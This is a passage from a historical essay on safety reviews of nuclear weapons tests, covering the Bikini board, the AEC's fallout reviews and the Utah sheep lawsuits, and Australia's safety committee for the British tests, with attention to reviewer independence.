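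In the final report, the Board also gave its verdict on the services' argument. It concluded that ships were generally unlikely to be primary targets for atomic bombs, that the tests gave no reason to abandon the existing principles of ship design, and that the country still needed ground, sea and air forces. This left every service with a role, as one might expect from a board with four officers on it, but it was probably right. One bomb disables ships over a small area, and ships at sea, unlike cities, can spread out. Oppenheimer, who had nothing to gain from protecting the Navy, had told Truman much the same about cities before the tests.

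The Board's account of the damage deserves a good deal of trust, though much of that trust rests on the accounts of other people who were present. Gee had no reason to flatter the Navy, and his observations agreed with the Board's. Edgar Batcheller, a Navy commander, reported that the target ships had generally stood up well, but even he found the radioactive contamination from the Baker test startling and threatening.

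### Stafford Warren and the contaminated ships

Scientists in the bomb project had expected Baker to spread heavy radioactive contamination. In autumn 1945 its weapons experts advised against an underwater test, estimating that about half of the radioactive fission products would end up in the sea nearby and that spray would contaminate a large area. A group leader at Los Alamos warned that the water near a surface explosion would be "a witch's brew". The British physicist William Penney predicted a column of water about 8,000 feet high, which would cover many ships as it collapsed. According to the Board, nobody predicted the base surge, a bank of radioactive mist that spread from the foot of the column. It moved at about 45 miles an hour and engulfed most of the target ships.

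Baker heavily contaminated all but nine of the target vessels. The total gamma dose on their decks ranged from roughly 300 to more than 8,000 roentgens, and in most cases a lethal dose built up within seven minutes. Four days after the explosion, inspection parties still could not safely spend any useful time on the ships at the centre. Within days, the Board reported to Washington that the "contaminated ships became radioactive stoves" and would have burned every living thing aboard. This was the operation's most important finding, but it concerned what would have happened to a crew in wartime. Blandy was meanwhile sending real crews aboard to wash the ships, some of which he wanted as targets for a third test.

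Stafford Warren, the insider who got this work stopped, was an Army medical officer and Blandy's adviser on radiation safety. At first he was fairly hopeful and told his wife that the cleaning would be finished by about 14 August. But the first washing usually cut a ship's radioactivity by only about half, and further washings achieved very little. Betts reported that essential workers could spend no more than half an hour below decks on the *New York* and the *Pensacola*.

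On 7 August Warren advised Blandy to end the work by the 15th. He had indirect evidence that plutonium, which was very hard to detect and toxic in minute quantities, had spread over the ships. Few of his instruments were still reliable. People who only lived on the lagoon were already receiving up to a tenth of the permitted daily dose of gamma radiation. Another officer reported that four of the six radiation monitors on the cruiser *Salt Lake City* had been overexposed. At first Blandy agreed only to slow the work. He and his officers found it hard to accept that a spotless deck could be dangerous. By 10 August he had ordered a halt, but he still hoped to clean ten ships for the third test if it could be done safely.

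That test never took place. Groves and others argued that it would divert a bomb and scarce staff from weapons work at Los Alamos, and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

Warren had no veto, and he worked for the man he was contradicting. He succeeded because he saw the measurements every day, knew how bad the instruments were, and kept asking. The Board's members had stayed at Bikini for both explosions but were back in Washington on 1 August, before the argument reached its decisive stage. Critics later called Warren too cautious, and subsequent studies suggested that he had overestimated the danger, but the Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the operation judged the halt prudent. Stopping was reasonable because the instruments were unreliable and he could not easily measure the poison.

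The outsiders did less well on this question. Their final report, written in 1947, stated that careful procedures and radiation safety measures had prevented any casualties from explosion or radiation. It was too soon to know this about radiation. After Baker, William Myers, one of Warren's monitors, had written to Warren that he did not think anyone was permanently injured, but that many people had probably received more radiation than their instruments could record. Nobody made a serious attempt to identify those who had taken in dangerous amounts. Some veterans later developed cancer, and in 1988 Congress stopped requiring them to prove their exposure. The tests may not have caused these cancers, but the Board should have waited to see whether such illnesses appeared before ruling out radiation casualties.

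The task force had been just as confident, calling Baker "an entire success" in its technical report, although it also warned there that plutonium on the ships might kill people who boarded them months later. On radiation, the Board seems to have depended heavily on the people it was judging, and it thanked Warren for his help in this field.

### What the public learned

There is little evidence that the panels made the tests more popular. The task force announced the Board's members on 28 March, and Truman announced the Commission's two days later. In early April, a Gallup poll found 47% of the public in favour of continuing the test programme, 35% against and 18% with no opinion. Without a comparable earlier poll, these figures cannot show whether the announcements changed public opinion. The Senate did not approve using American warships as targets until 14 June, after Blandy had reviewed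 how many he needed. By the time the Board's first public report came out on 11 July, the journalists at Bikini had already told their readers that Able was a disappointment.

The public never received the Board's full conclusions while they were current. The Board held its last meeting on 24 June 1947. In its final report, it proposed that Congress redefine aggression to include preparing an atomic attack, and that the President should then have a duty to strike first. The Joint Chiefs had invited comments on strategy, so the Board was within its instructions, but this put the findings on blast and radiation in the same document as an argument for preventive war.

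The final report was top secret, so the Board prepared a shorter version for the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, asked for more cuts, and the Joint Chiefs made others. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs wanted to remove the passages on striking first. But in their own paper of December 1947, they considered the shortened version suitable for release from a military standpoint, bracketed those passages as political matters outside their responsibility, and recommended that Truman decide.

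Compton accepted this procedure in a letter of 18 December 1947, but he found some of the cuts hard to understand because the same facts had already appeared in officially cleared publications. He wrote that the whole Board felt a duty to make its views on policy public, although members disagreed about when and how. He also reminded the Joint Chiefs that, before joining the Board, he and Dewey had obtained James Forrestal's agreement that they could comment publicly on anything to do with the tests except military secrets. Dewey now intended to do so. The two men could therefore publish their opinions but not all the evidence behind them, as is also true of evaluators of AI models whose contracts protect a company's confidential information.

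Forrestal was Secretary of the Navy when he made that agreement. By the end of 1947 he had become Secretary of Defense, and senior officials in his department and the State Department strongly objected to releasing even the shortened report. They did not want a detailed public discussion of atomic warfare, and they thought it diplomatically impossible to publish a case for preventive war. It is unclear whether Truman formally refused. The government declassified the report in 1975.

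## Fallout reviews inside the US testing agency, 1951–1963

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, ran the nuclear weapons tests that began in Nevada in 1951 and also judged their danger to people living downwind. By law, it developed and tested weapons, encouraged industry to use atomic energy, and regulated that industry to protect public health (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997, *Controlling the Atom*). For its own tests, it also set the radiation limits for people living nearby and told them they were safe. An AEC official who reported a dangerous dose would be reporting his own agency's failure and giving its opponents a reason to stop the tests.

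By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, atmospheric tests in Nevada released about 12 billion curies of radioactive material, more than 400 times as much as underground tests there released up to 1970.

### Choosing when to fire

The day before each Nevada test, forecasters briefed the test manager, his scientific director and an advisory panel with experts in public health, medicine, weather, fallout and blast. They covered the winds up to the greatest height the cloud could reach, the likely path of the debris, and the largest dose that anyone on or off the site could conceivably receive. They reported any changes shortly before the crew armed the device, and kept measuring the winds, usually every half-hour. The panel advised the test manager but had no veto. He could still postpone the shot a few seconds before it was due.

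This account comes from *Health Aspects of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Dunning, 1964), an AEC pamphlet. Gordon Dunning was deputy director of the agency's Division of Operational Safety, so he was describing a system he helped run. He counted more than 200 delays, mostly to wait for winds that would keep fallout away from towns, and put their cost at millions of dollars. If that count is right, the review had real influence over the timing of tests.

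But the panel could make tests safer only by the standard it applied. That standard was mainly a limit of 10 roentgens in 10 years on the gamma radiation a person would receive from fallout on the ground. Dunning's highest estimate was 13.5 roentgens for anyone near the site and about 6 for a whole community.

The Public Health Service, a separate federal agency, supplied the off-site monitors under an agreement with the AEC. Before a typical test, five to ten teams of two drove into the area where forecasters expected fallout. During some test series as many as 1,600 people wore film badges, which darken when radiation strikes them. The monitors had their own employer, but they depended on the AEC for their role at the site and on staff attached to the site for advice on where to look. Until 1962 the Air Force flew the aircraft that sampled the clouds. The Public Health Service could report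 a high reading, but it could not stop the next test. (Monitoring stations run by local people came much later.)

### Bravo

A fallout forecast depends on the size of the explosion as well as the wind. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini, the AEC and a military task force exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo. They expected about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15. The designers relied on one isotope, lithium-6, to produce tritium for the fusion reaction, and assumed that the lithium-7 mixed with it would contribute little. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium. This was a mistake about nuclear physics that better weather advice could not have corrected, and secrecy kept almost everyone outside the weapons programme from checking the design.

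Fallout fell on inhabited islands to the east. Dunning estimated that 64 people from Rongelap each received about 175 roentgens. Of these, 58 developed skin lesions, 13 of them deep, and 35 lost some hair. Fallout also burned American servicemen on another island and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*). One of the crew died that September.

Dunning attributed the islanders' exposure to a shift in the wind. That explanation is incomplete because it leaves out that the explosion was larger than predicted. A larger explosion makes more fallout and lifts it into different winds. Forecasters had also reported by midnight before the test that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead.

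The AEC and the armed services investigated their own test, and their own doctors treated and studied the islanders. On 11 March the AEC announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity during a routine test, and that nobody had burns. Burns began to appear within days. The agency did not publish an account of how far dangerous fallout could spread until February 1955. By then Japanese chemists had analysed ash that the fishing boat had carried back to Japan, beyond the AEC's control, and found an unusual isotope, uranium-237. From this the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that much of the bomb's energy, and most of its fallout, came from splitting ordinary uranium, which the AEC had kept secret.

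Comments from inside the agency may have made Dunning's pamphlet more careful. The draft he circulated for comment called the islanders' doses the highest ever experienced from weapons tests, which the published version changed to the highest ever reported by the United States. The draft also gave the fisherman's cause of death as hepatitis, not directly attributable to radiation. The published version attributed the death to a liver disorder complicated by jaundice and pneumonia, and dropped the remark about radiation.

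### The Utah sheep

The AEC also investigated harm that its tests might have done in Nevada and Utah. In the spring of 1953 it exploded 11 devices. Two of them, Nancy on 24 March and Harry on 19 May, dropped the most fallout on areas where 11,710 sheep were grazing, between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site. That spring and summer, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died, according to Christensen (1982), the federal judge who twice heard the owners' case, *Bulloch v. United States*.

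When the first investigators arrived in June, the carcasses were gone, so they examined surviving sheep with similar sores. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian at a Navy radiation laboratory, found radioactivity in the bone marrow and concluded that radiation had at least contributed to the deaths. Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores were identical to those on cattle burned by the Trinity test. He also mentioned an owner who had moved his flock away in February, before the tests, and saw no such symptoms. Monroe Holmes of the Public Health Service described full-term lambs half the normal size, born to ewes with little or no milk.

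The AEC then commissioned experiments and comparisons at its own laboratories. On 27 October 1953 the investigators met AEC officials at Los Alamos. Dunning, the meeting's secretary, drafted a short report stating that, in the experts' opinion, the preponderance of evidence was against fallout as a contributing cause. Those present signed it, although Veenstra, Holmes and Thompsett still disagreed, according to the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015). In its final report, in January 1954, the AEC ruled out radiation even as a contributing factor. The Public Health Service and the Bureau of Animal Industry concurred, but Utah's health department did not concur after reviewing the report.

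The owners sued, and Judge Sherman Christensen tried the case without a jury in 1956. He held that the government had been negligent because it had given no warnings and had not tried to find out where the herds were. But the owners also had to prove that fallout had caused the losses. Government experts testified that the sheep could not have received more than 5 roentgens, and that drought, malnutrition and disease were the likely causes. Two of the three veterinarians seemed to have changed their minds. Christensen found for the government, but admitted that the exact cause still bothered him. The owners' lawyer alleged a cover-up, but Christensen could not believe that investigators would hide a danger to the people living in the same fallout.

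### Fraud on the court

*Bomb tests*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that a House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the government had lied about the dangers of fallout. The owners went back to court because of documents released for congressional hearings. In 1982, 26 years after his first ruling, Christensen changed his mind, found that the government had committed fraud on the court, and ordered a new trial.

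Part of his reasoning concerned lambs at Hanford, an AEC site in Washington state where Leo Bustad had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. One group of ewes produced nine lambs. Four were stillborn, the rest weighed about half as much as normal lambs, and the ewes had too little milk. This closely matched what Holmes saw in Utah. Yet in his comparison for the AEC, Bustad wrote that the Utah sheep showed no sign of the damage found in the experiments, and he cited the lamb study only in the references. Bustad explained that the AEC had asked him only about premature lambing. About 20 of the Utah lambs were premature, while more than 2,300 had died after a full-term pregnancy.

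Christensen also doubted the figure of 5 roentgens. The AEC staff report that contained it also recorded up to 2 and 4 milliroentgens an hour on the backs of surviving sheep, without mentioning that someone had taken these readings 26 days after the exposure. Fallout decays quickly at first, so the delay matters a great deal. A standard rough rule is:

dose rate at time *t* = dose rate on arrival × (*t* / arrival time)^−1.2

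total dose = 5 × arrival time × dose rate on arrival

If the fallout arrived after 4 hours, a reading of 4 milliroentgens an hour at 26 days (624 hours) implies about 1.7 roentgens an hour on arrival and a total dose of 5 × 4 × 1.7, or about 34 roentgens. The lower reading implies a total of about 17. These figures are crude, because fallout can drop out of the wool and an instrument held against a fleece can exaggerate the dose to the rest of the animal. Christensen estimated 30 to 100 roentgens, possibly higher.

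His most damaging evidence was the correspondence with witnesses. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped prepare the defence, wrote to Veenstra in 1955 that he would not like to go into the case with their corps divided. He sent Thompsett a model letter withdrawing his original opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. When the owners formally asked whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed. But Veenstra had restated his view in a letter he marked as unsent, and one of the government's lawyers had a copy. Christensen thought the officials wanted to protect the testing programme, which they believed the country needed. He found no central conspiracy and no motive of personal gain.

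In 1985 an appeal court reversed him, by five judges to two. For the majority, Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, reasoned that the owners had the veterinarians' reports and the radiation data before the first trial and had chosen how to use them. The Hanford data were public, and Bustad had cited them. The witnesses accused of hiding evidence denied it under oath. The owners had also waited about 25 years. Fraud on the court meant corrupting the court itself, and false statements or even perjury by a witness did not meet that standard. On the cause of the deaths, Seth noted that the Hanford ewes had developed underactive thyroids, while the Utah ewes had no thyroid abnormality. Losses had also begun before Harry, in unusually cold weather.

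The two dissenting judges objected that the majority had substituted its own view of the witnesses for that of the trial judge, who alone had heard them. They thought the relevant questions were whether the government had tried to make the owners less likely to find the lamb study and whether its lawyers had taken part, not whether more diligent owners might have found it.

The cause of the deaths remains uncertain. The healthy thyroids are good evidence against a large dose of radioactive iodine. But Veenstra had objected that iodine was a tiny part of the radioactivity the sheep swallowed, that the Hanford sheep had been well fed, and that few samples of bone or tissue from Utah had been properly analyzed. Later estimates of the dose disagreed. Two laboratory scientists supported the government's low figures, while Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, concluded that fallout had clearly caused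 deaths.

The evidence about the AEC's conduct is stronger, because the letters survive. Even if the appeal court was right about the law, the agreement among experts in 1956 was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The defence had pressed some of them to agree, and Veenstra was prepared to defer to AEC experiments whose data he had not seen. The owners never got their second trial. In 1990 a House committee removed them from a bill to compensate fallout victims, according to the Deseret News article *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990).

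### The Academy's study

After Bravo made fallout a worldwide concern, the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, began a study of radiation in 1955. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, so the AEC did not control the funding, but some panel members had ties to the AEC. Warren Weaver, a foundation official, chaired the genetics panel, which included Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, and scientists from the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory. Shields Warren, a former head of the AEC's biology and medicine division, chaired the panel on other medical effects.

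*The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, published in June 1956, contained findings that both critics and defenders of testing could cite. Its geneticists concluded that any dose to the reproductive organs, however small, does genetic harm in proportion to its size. They recommended limiting the average dose from man-made sources to 10 roentgens by the age of 30. But they estimated that if testing continued at its recent rate, fallout would contribute about 0.1 roentgen over 30 years, far less than medical X-rays.

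The first conclusion made it harder to call any test harmless. By 1964 Dunning accepted that it was prudent to assume harm was proportional to dose, and acknowledged that this left no sharp line between safe and dangerous doses. Officials then had to weigh the harm against the benefits of testing, a judgment that expertise in genetics could not settle. The second conclusion was an average over the whole population, and the panels relied heavily on fallout data from the AEC's own programme to reach it. The average could reassure most Americans about their own dose, but it gave little information about the dose to a child in southern Utah.

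### Iodine in milk

The danger to that child came mainly from iodine-131, which settles on pasture. Cows eat it, and it passes through their milk into the thyroid of anyone who drinks it. Dunning gave the usual assumption that the thyroid takes up 30% of the iodine swallowed, whatever its size. An infant's thyroid weighs about 2 grams and an adult's about 20, so the same glass of milk gives the infant's thyroid ten times the dose. A monitor could therefore measure an acceptable level of gamma radiation in the pasture while children drinking the milk received a far larger dose to the thyroid.

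The AEC did not measure iodine in milk around the Nevada site in the early years. Dunning said this was because scientists inside and outside the government had agreed that external radiation would be the limiting danger. If so, consulting more outside scientists would not have helped, because they shared the AEC's assumption.

Measurements from the Public Health Service's national milk-sampling network did help. The highest annual average came from St Louis, more than 1,000 miles from the test site, where infants' thyroids received a dose of about 1.5 roentgens in the year from August 1957. Dunning conceded that levels had probably been higher in places near the site during the heavy testing of the 1950s.

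Knapp, then still at the AEC, tried to work out how much higher. He used the relationship between fallout on pasture and iodine in milk to reconstruct doses for years when nobody had tested the milk. He estimated that infants in St George, Utah, who drank local milk after Harry could have received 120 to 440 rads to the thyroid. Since a rad is about the same as a roentgen for this purpose, that is at least 20 times the highest external dose Dunning gave for any community. Dunning and other officials objected to his draft, and the AEC put it through a special review before releasing it in 1963. *Nature* published a version the next year.

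In his 1964 pamphlet, Dunning did not mention Knapp when discussing iodine, but he dismissed calculations of this kind as severely uncertain. The criticism was fair, since the amount of iodine in milk depends on what the cows ate and when. But the uncertainty was so large because the AEC had not sampled the milk. Evidence from the Marshall Islands also contradicted the agency's earlier confidence. Dunning had mentioned a possible lag in the growth of the exposed children, and doctors later traced it to thyroids damaged by radioactive iodine.

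Knapp was an insider, as Stafford Warren had been at Bikini, and the Academy's panels were more independent by most tests. The panels changed how people interpreted known doses but could not discover unmeasured ones. The chemists' measurements of ash and the Public Health Service's measurements of milk could reveal such doses, and other scientists could check the results without relying on the AEC's account. The measurements had to be prompt because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, leaving only about a thousandth after 80 days. When Knapp asked about the milk that children in St George drank in May 1953, about nine years had passed and it could no longer be tested.

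## Australia's safety committee for the British tests, 1952–1963

Unlike the panels at Bikini and the advisers in Nevada, Australia's Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee could veto tests, yet it let Britain carry out unsafe ones. Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission of 1984–85, in which McClelland and colleagues questioned many of the people involved and read British papers that had been secret for 30 years.

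### British assurances

Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, agreed in principle to a British test in September 1950, three days after Britain asked. At most two other ministers knew. When his government formally agreed in May 1951, the only safety advice it had received was a British message that the explosion would contaminate part of the Monte Bello Islands, off the north-west coast, for about three years. In January 1952 Menzies asked the British for a "categorical and authoritative statement" that the effects would be harmless. McClelland and colleagues found that he received one five days later, without the supporting calculations.

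Britain kept secrets from Australia partly because it feared that sharing them would spoil its chances of regaining access to American atomic research, which an American law of 1946 had cut off. British officials also wanted to avoid scrutiny. In March 1952 E. L. Sykes of the Commonwealth Relations Office advised the British mission in Canberra against giving Menzies a detailed memorandum. Sykes wrote that Menzies would need his own scientists to comment on it, and that they might disagree about the risks or ask to be closer to the test.

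Three scientists from Australia attended the first test, Hurricane, on 3 October 1952. Leslie Martin advised the Defence Department, Alan Butement was chief scientist at the Department of Supply, and Ernest Titterton had recently moved from Britain to become a professor of physics in Canberra. The British offered Martin such restricted access that the Defence Committee, a body of senior officials, took the offer as an insult. One member suggested telling the British to "stuff their bomb up their jumpers". Martin went anyway, but he and Butement had too little time and information to judge whether the test was safe, and no power to stop it. Some fallout reached the mainland. McClelland and colleagues thought it unlikely to have exceeded the planners' no-risk level, but nobody had recorded the contamination there.

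For the two Totem tests of October 1953, at Emu in the South Australian desert, the British let Martin and Titterton examine a study of the expected fallout. In June the two men assured Menzies that the explosions would injure no "habitations or living beings". Titterton later told McClelland and colleagues that he had assumed Menzies would understand that "impossible" was not meant literally. The study assumed a yield of 5 kilotons, which the two men could not check. The actual yields were close to 10 kilotons, which would have produced roughly twice as much radioactive material. The British also fired the first bomb in winds that the study had shown to be unsafe, and fallout in inhabited areas exceeded the study's limits. Aboriginal people near Wallatinna described a black mist that made some of them sick. McClelland and colleagues believed these accounts, but could not tell whether radiation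 or fear had caused the vomiting.

### The committee and its veto

The Australian government set up the Safety Committee before the fourth of the twelve major tests. Its members had to satisfy themselves that each explosion took place only when it was safe. Menzies required that no member have a conflict of interest over the programme's success, and the British vetted the members. Martin was the first chairman, and Titterton succeeded him.

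McClelland and colleagues concluded that Titterton did not meet Menzies's requirement. He had worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and William Penney, who directed the British tests, had wanted him as technical director for Hurricane. Titterton declined but took part as an expert in telemetry, the remote reading of instruments. In 1952 a British official described him as "entirely freelance", because none of the governments involved employed him. But he had a stake in the success of a project he had helped with and believed in.

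The committee's record on the major tests, according to McClelland and colleagues, was as follows:

| Series | Information the committee had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, 1956: two tests at Monte Bello | Not enough | Hurried tests in marginal weather; parts of both clouds crossed the mainland |
| Buffalo, 1956: four tests at Maralinga, South Australia | Adequate | Three tests broke the agreed firing conditions; the other contaminated the village where the staff lived |
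| Antler, 1957: three tests at Maralinga | Adequate | Two tests met the fallout limits; the third exceeded them |

The committee's reports on Mosaic were misleading. Soon after the second explosion, it told the Minister for Supply that the cloud had not crossed the coast. Its chairman had advised the minister that conditions for that test were ideal for the safety of the mainland, advice that McClelland and colleagues called "grossly misleading and irresponsible". The committee's report also left out the unexpected winds and the difficulty of meeting the firing conditions. Because the fallout stayed below the limits set for the tests, the government had little reason to doubt the committee.

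The Buffalo tests are stronger evidence against the committee, because it knew enough to advise the government properly and had proposed the firing conditions. Before the first test, the forecast showed that fallout would break those conditions. The second test required that no rain be forecast within 500 miles, but forecasters expected rain within 250 miles, and it fell within 100 miles. Contamination of the village after the third test was minor, but McClelland and colleagues judged that the conditions ruled out firing. Before the fourth, the forecast showed fallout above the limit in inhabited country more than 100 miles away. If the committee had used its veto whenever a forecast broke its own rules, it would have stopped at least three of the four tests until conditions improved.

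Some people were at risk because both the developer and the committee had overlooked them. The British chose Maralinga on the false assumption that its traditional Aboriginal owners no longer used the land. Before Totem, a single patrol officer, Walter MacDougall, had to find and warn people scattered over more than 100,000 square kilometres. At Buffalo he had two inexperienced colleagues, and officials discouraged reports of Aboriginal people in the area. One family, the Milpuddies, walked onto the range and slept beside a bomb crater (Palling, 1985, *Britain has left Australia with a million-year nuclear legacy*). McClelland and colleagues concluded that if the Buffalo explosions injured no Aboriginal people, this was luck.

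The Antler tests were better organised, but the fallout criteria allowed about twice as much contamination as the government had approved a year earlier. A new radiation committee approved the permitted doses, and the Safety Committee decided how much contamination would produce them. The government made no decision on contamination. In the Antler test called Tadje, the British used radioactive cobalt pellets as a tracer. McClelland and colleagues believed that Titterton was the only committee member who knew about them. He told neither his colleagues nor the officer in charge of radiation safety on the range, and the British scientists broke an agreement to tell that officer before they left. People found the pellets by accident many months later, and those who collected them received radiation that a warning could have prevented.

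The committee was also hostile to outside criticism. Hedley Marston, a biochemist at Australia's national research organisation, measured radioactive iodine in the thyroids of grazing animals. After the second Mosaic test, some samples gave 8,000 to 24,000 counts per 100 seconds, compared with a normal background of about 50. The committee told Menzies that contamination of the mainland was near the lowest detectable level. The British laboratory estimated that even 34,000 counts corresponded to only 0.03% of the permissible dose, and Marston accepted that the iodine was not a serious danger. He worried more about radioactive strontium, which he had not measured. McClelland and colleagues noted that iodine has since proved the greater concern, particularly through milk.

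Marston published all his iodine measurements. The British and the committee made him remove two graphs that could have revealed the bomb's design, which was reasonable. But the committee, which reviewed the tests, was more defensive here than the British, who developed the bomb. It also fought Marston's comments on health and his criticism of its integrity, while Penney wrote that he did not want to stop Marston from discussing safety.

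### Plutonium at Maralinga

Between 1953 and 1963 the British also ran about 600 "minor trials" in Australia, nearly all at Maralinga. They tested parts of weapons, or what would happen to a weapon in an accident, and often used conventional explosives to scatter toxic or radioactive material. Some could have taken place in Britain, but a British official wrote in 1958 that his director considered radioactive contamination there "politically impossible". The Safety Committee had no veto over minor trials, according to McClelland and colleagues, but the government relied heavily on its advice.

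In practice, that advice was often Titterton's. McClelland and colleagues concluded that he recommended the original programme for 1959 without consulting the committee. In June of that year Penney asked him how best to get approval to add Vixen A, which would include burning plutonium to see how it spread in a fire. The committee supported the proposal, and Titterton told the Minister for Supply that it involved plutonium. Athol Townley, the Minister for Defence, replied that he had complete confidence in Titterton and his committee. Townley also confused Maralinga with the Woomera rocket range. Nobody considered how the plutonium, half of which would remain after 24,000 years, might affect Maralinga in the long term.

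The Vixen B trials followed in 1960 and were more dangerous and more politically awkward. A nuclear weapon works only if its conventional explosives go off together and squeeze the core evenly. In Vixen B the British set the explosives off unevenly, as a crash or fire might, and measured how close the result came to a nuclear explosion. The nuclear powers had suspended testing and were negotiating a ban in Geneva, so Britain did not want anyone to mistake these trials for nuclear tests.

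British ministers approved a plan to ask Titterton informally how to present the trials to his government. Two visitors from the British weapons laboratory saw him early in 1960, and he raised no objection in principle. A British letter of 22 February recorded his agreement that they should avoid formal communications about the trials. In April the committee accepted the safety arrangements, citing information it had received during the visit. McClelland and colleagues found that the visitors had briefed only Titterton, so the other members depended on what he passed on. Nobody wrote up the minutes of the committee's six meetings between late January and late August.

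The arrangement began to fail in May, when the board that managed Maralinga complained that it knew too little to recommend the trials. Officials suggested that Martin see all the material. On 9 August, Titterton wrote to the British laboratory that he would knock "firmly on the head" the suggestion that his committee had too little information. He warned that Martin would insist on documents and advised the laboratory to state that the fission yield would be zero in all cases.

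This was false. The British safety statement for 1960 said that some rounds might produce a nuclear reaction, and a scientist involved later agreed that a Vixen B trial could fairly be called a "very small atomic explosion". The fission released less energy than the conventional explosives did, so Titterton could have truthfully described it as small, but the plutonium was the greater danger. The 12 Vixen B experiments used 22.2 kilograms of it. About 2 kilograms were still scattered over the range in 1985, and McClelland and colleagues presumed that the rest was in burial pits.

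From 1960, proposals also went to the Defence Department's scientific adviser and another of its officials, who made recommendations to their minister. More people now had to agree, and they asked for more details. The safety statement that arrived in September 1961 was the first to name plutonium among the materials for Vixen B. By 1963 the procedure was more formal and Titterton had less influence. The wider review led to better-informed decisions, but the government still approved the Vixen B trials of 1961 and 1963, which brought plutonium into Australia. McClelland and colleagues concluded that the Vixen trials should never have taken place at Maralinga.

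The committee also misjudged the later clean-up. According to Palling, Britain offered in the mid-1960s to make the range fit for permanent habitation, and the committee declined. Palling doubted that Britain would have carried out such a large operation. The committee had assumed that nobody was likely to live there permanently, even in the distant future. The British then ploughed plutonium into the soil, which made some areas harder to clean properly.

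### Watchers and watched

McClelland and colleagues blamed an atmosphere of "mutual trust between the watchers and the watched". They wrote that the watchers should have been much harder to convince and should have demanded more than assurances. They described Titterton as "their man", meaning Britain's, from first to last. Titterton told the Commission that the two countries' scientists had been a team, and he saw nothing improper in working closely with the British, but a safety committee has to be able to tell the scientists it works with to stop.

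Of the five ways the committee could lack independence, money explains its failures least, because the British did not employ Titterton. Lack of authority matters for the minor trials, because the committee could only advise on those, whereas it could veto the major ones. Lack of information helps explain the failures at Mosaic and Vixen B, but not at Buffalo, where the committee had the forecasts and let the British fire against its own conditions.

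The appointments were probably the deeper problem. Australia let Britain vet the members and did not enforce its own rule against conflicts of interest. As chairman, Titterton could then withhold facts that the other members needed to make their judgments. The members' reasons for allowing the Buffalo tests are harder to prove. They most likely sympathised with the programme, but they may also have thought their limits were cautious enough to relax slightly.

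Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting the committee. It reported to ministers, and the British and Australian governments controlled most of what journalists could learn. For the Buffalo and Antler tests, the governments told the public more than before, mainly to calm fears, but did not explain the true hazards. Outsiders who didn't know the firing conditions could not have noticed that the committee had allowed the British to break them.

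### Was the Commission fair?

The Commission was Australian, and Australia stood to gain from its conclusion that Britain should pay for a new clean-up. Other reviewers had judged the safety of the tests much more favourably. The Australian Ionising Radiation Advisory Council's *British nuclear tests in Australia* (1983) concluded that every test had met the criteria for safe firing and that the precautions for Aboriginal people were carefully planned and carried out.

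According to McClelland and colleagues, these findings contradicted evidence available to the Council. Like the committee it was reviewing, the Council had made the mistake of relying on interested parties. With one exception, it had spoken only to people with an interest in showing that the safety measures had worked. It may have agreed with a minister to limit its inquiries, but it gave the impression of a thorough investigation. In May 1984 an expert committee under Charles Kerr reviewed the fallout data again, and two months later the government instructed the Royal Commission to take the Kerr committee's report into account.

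The Commission found that the radiation limits for participants in the major tests were reasonable by the international standards of the time, and that the arrangements to protect participants at Buffalo were well planned and sound. Palling, a documentary producer who had spent nine months researching the tests, complained that press coverage had left out such favourable findings. The Commission thought fallout had probably caused some cancers in Australia but could not say how many. Palling cited a study for a government laboratory that put the number between one and 14.

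The good findings mostly concern people working on the tests, whose protection was largely Britain's responsibility. That protection was uneven. At Totem, the British had prepared to decontaminate a Royal Air Force aircraft that flew through the first cloud. They had made no such plans for the Australian aircraft that sampled it, because the scientific director at Emu had given an assurance that contamination was unlikely to be a problem. Several of those aircraft came back contaminated, and McClelland and colleagues called it negligent to send the crews without instructions or protective clothing.

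Roff (2023), in *'Truth Is the Daughter of Time, Not of Authority'*, argues that the Commission made Titterton a scapegoat and portrayed him as a British plant and Menzies as a dupe. She says Menzies knew about Titterton's role and willingly supported the British programme. She points out that Australian newspapers reported in September 1952 that Titterton would be a key member of the British scientific team. Titterton testified that Menzies had asked him both to help Penney and to protect Australians, and Roff thinks this account deserves respect, at least for Hurricane.

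She is right that Titterton did not hide his work for the British in 1952. His account of the safety instructions is less certain, because McClelland and colleagues found no document to support it. They showed that he was wrong about when the British first approached him. They also criticised Menzies for agreeing to the tests without consulting his Cabinet or knowing the dangers.

Menzies's knowledge in 1952 also does little to excuse what Titterton did later. By then Menzies had asked for a committee without conflicts of interest, and Titterton was keeping information from its members. If Menzies knowingly accepted Titterton's divided loyalties, he shares the blame for the appointment, but the letters about Vixen B still show that Titterton, as safety chairman, helped the developer get past his own government.

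## The panel that reviewed underground tests, 1968–1989

After 1963 a treaty confined American nuclear tests to underground sites and banned any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Testing underground removed most of the fallout, but leaks and earthquakes were still dangers. An underground explosion can release natural stress in the surrounding rock, much as a small earthquake does. By 1968 the AEC was planning explosions of a megaton or more, and it was unclear how large an earthquake they might set off.

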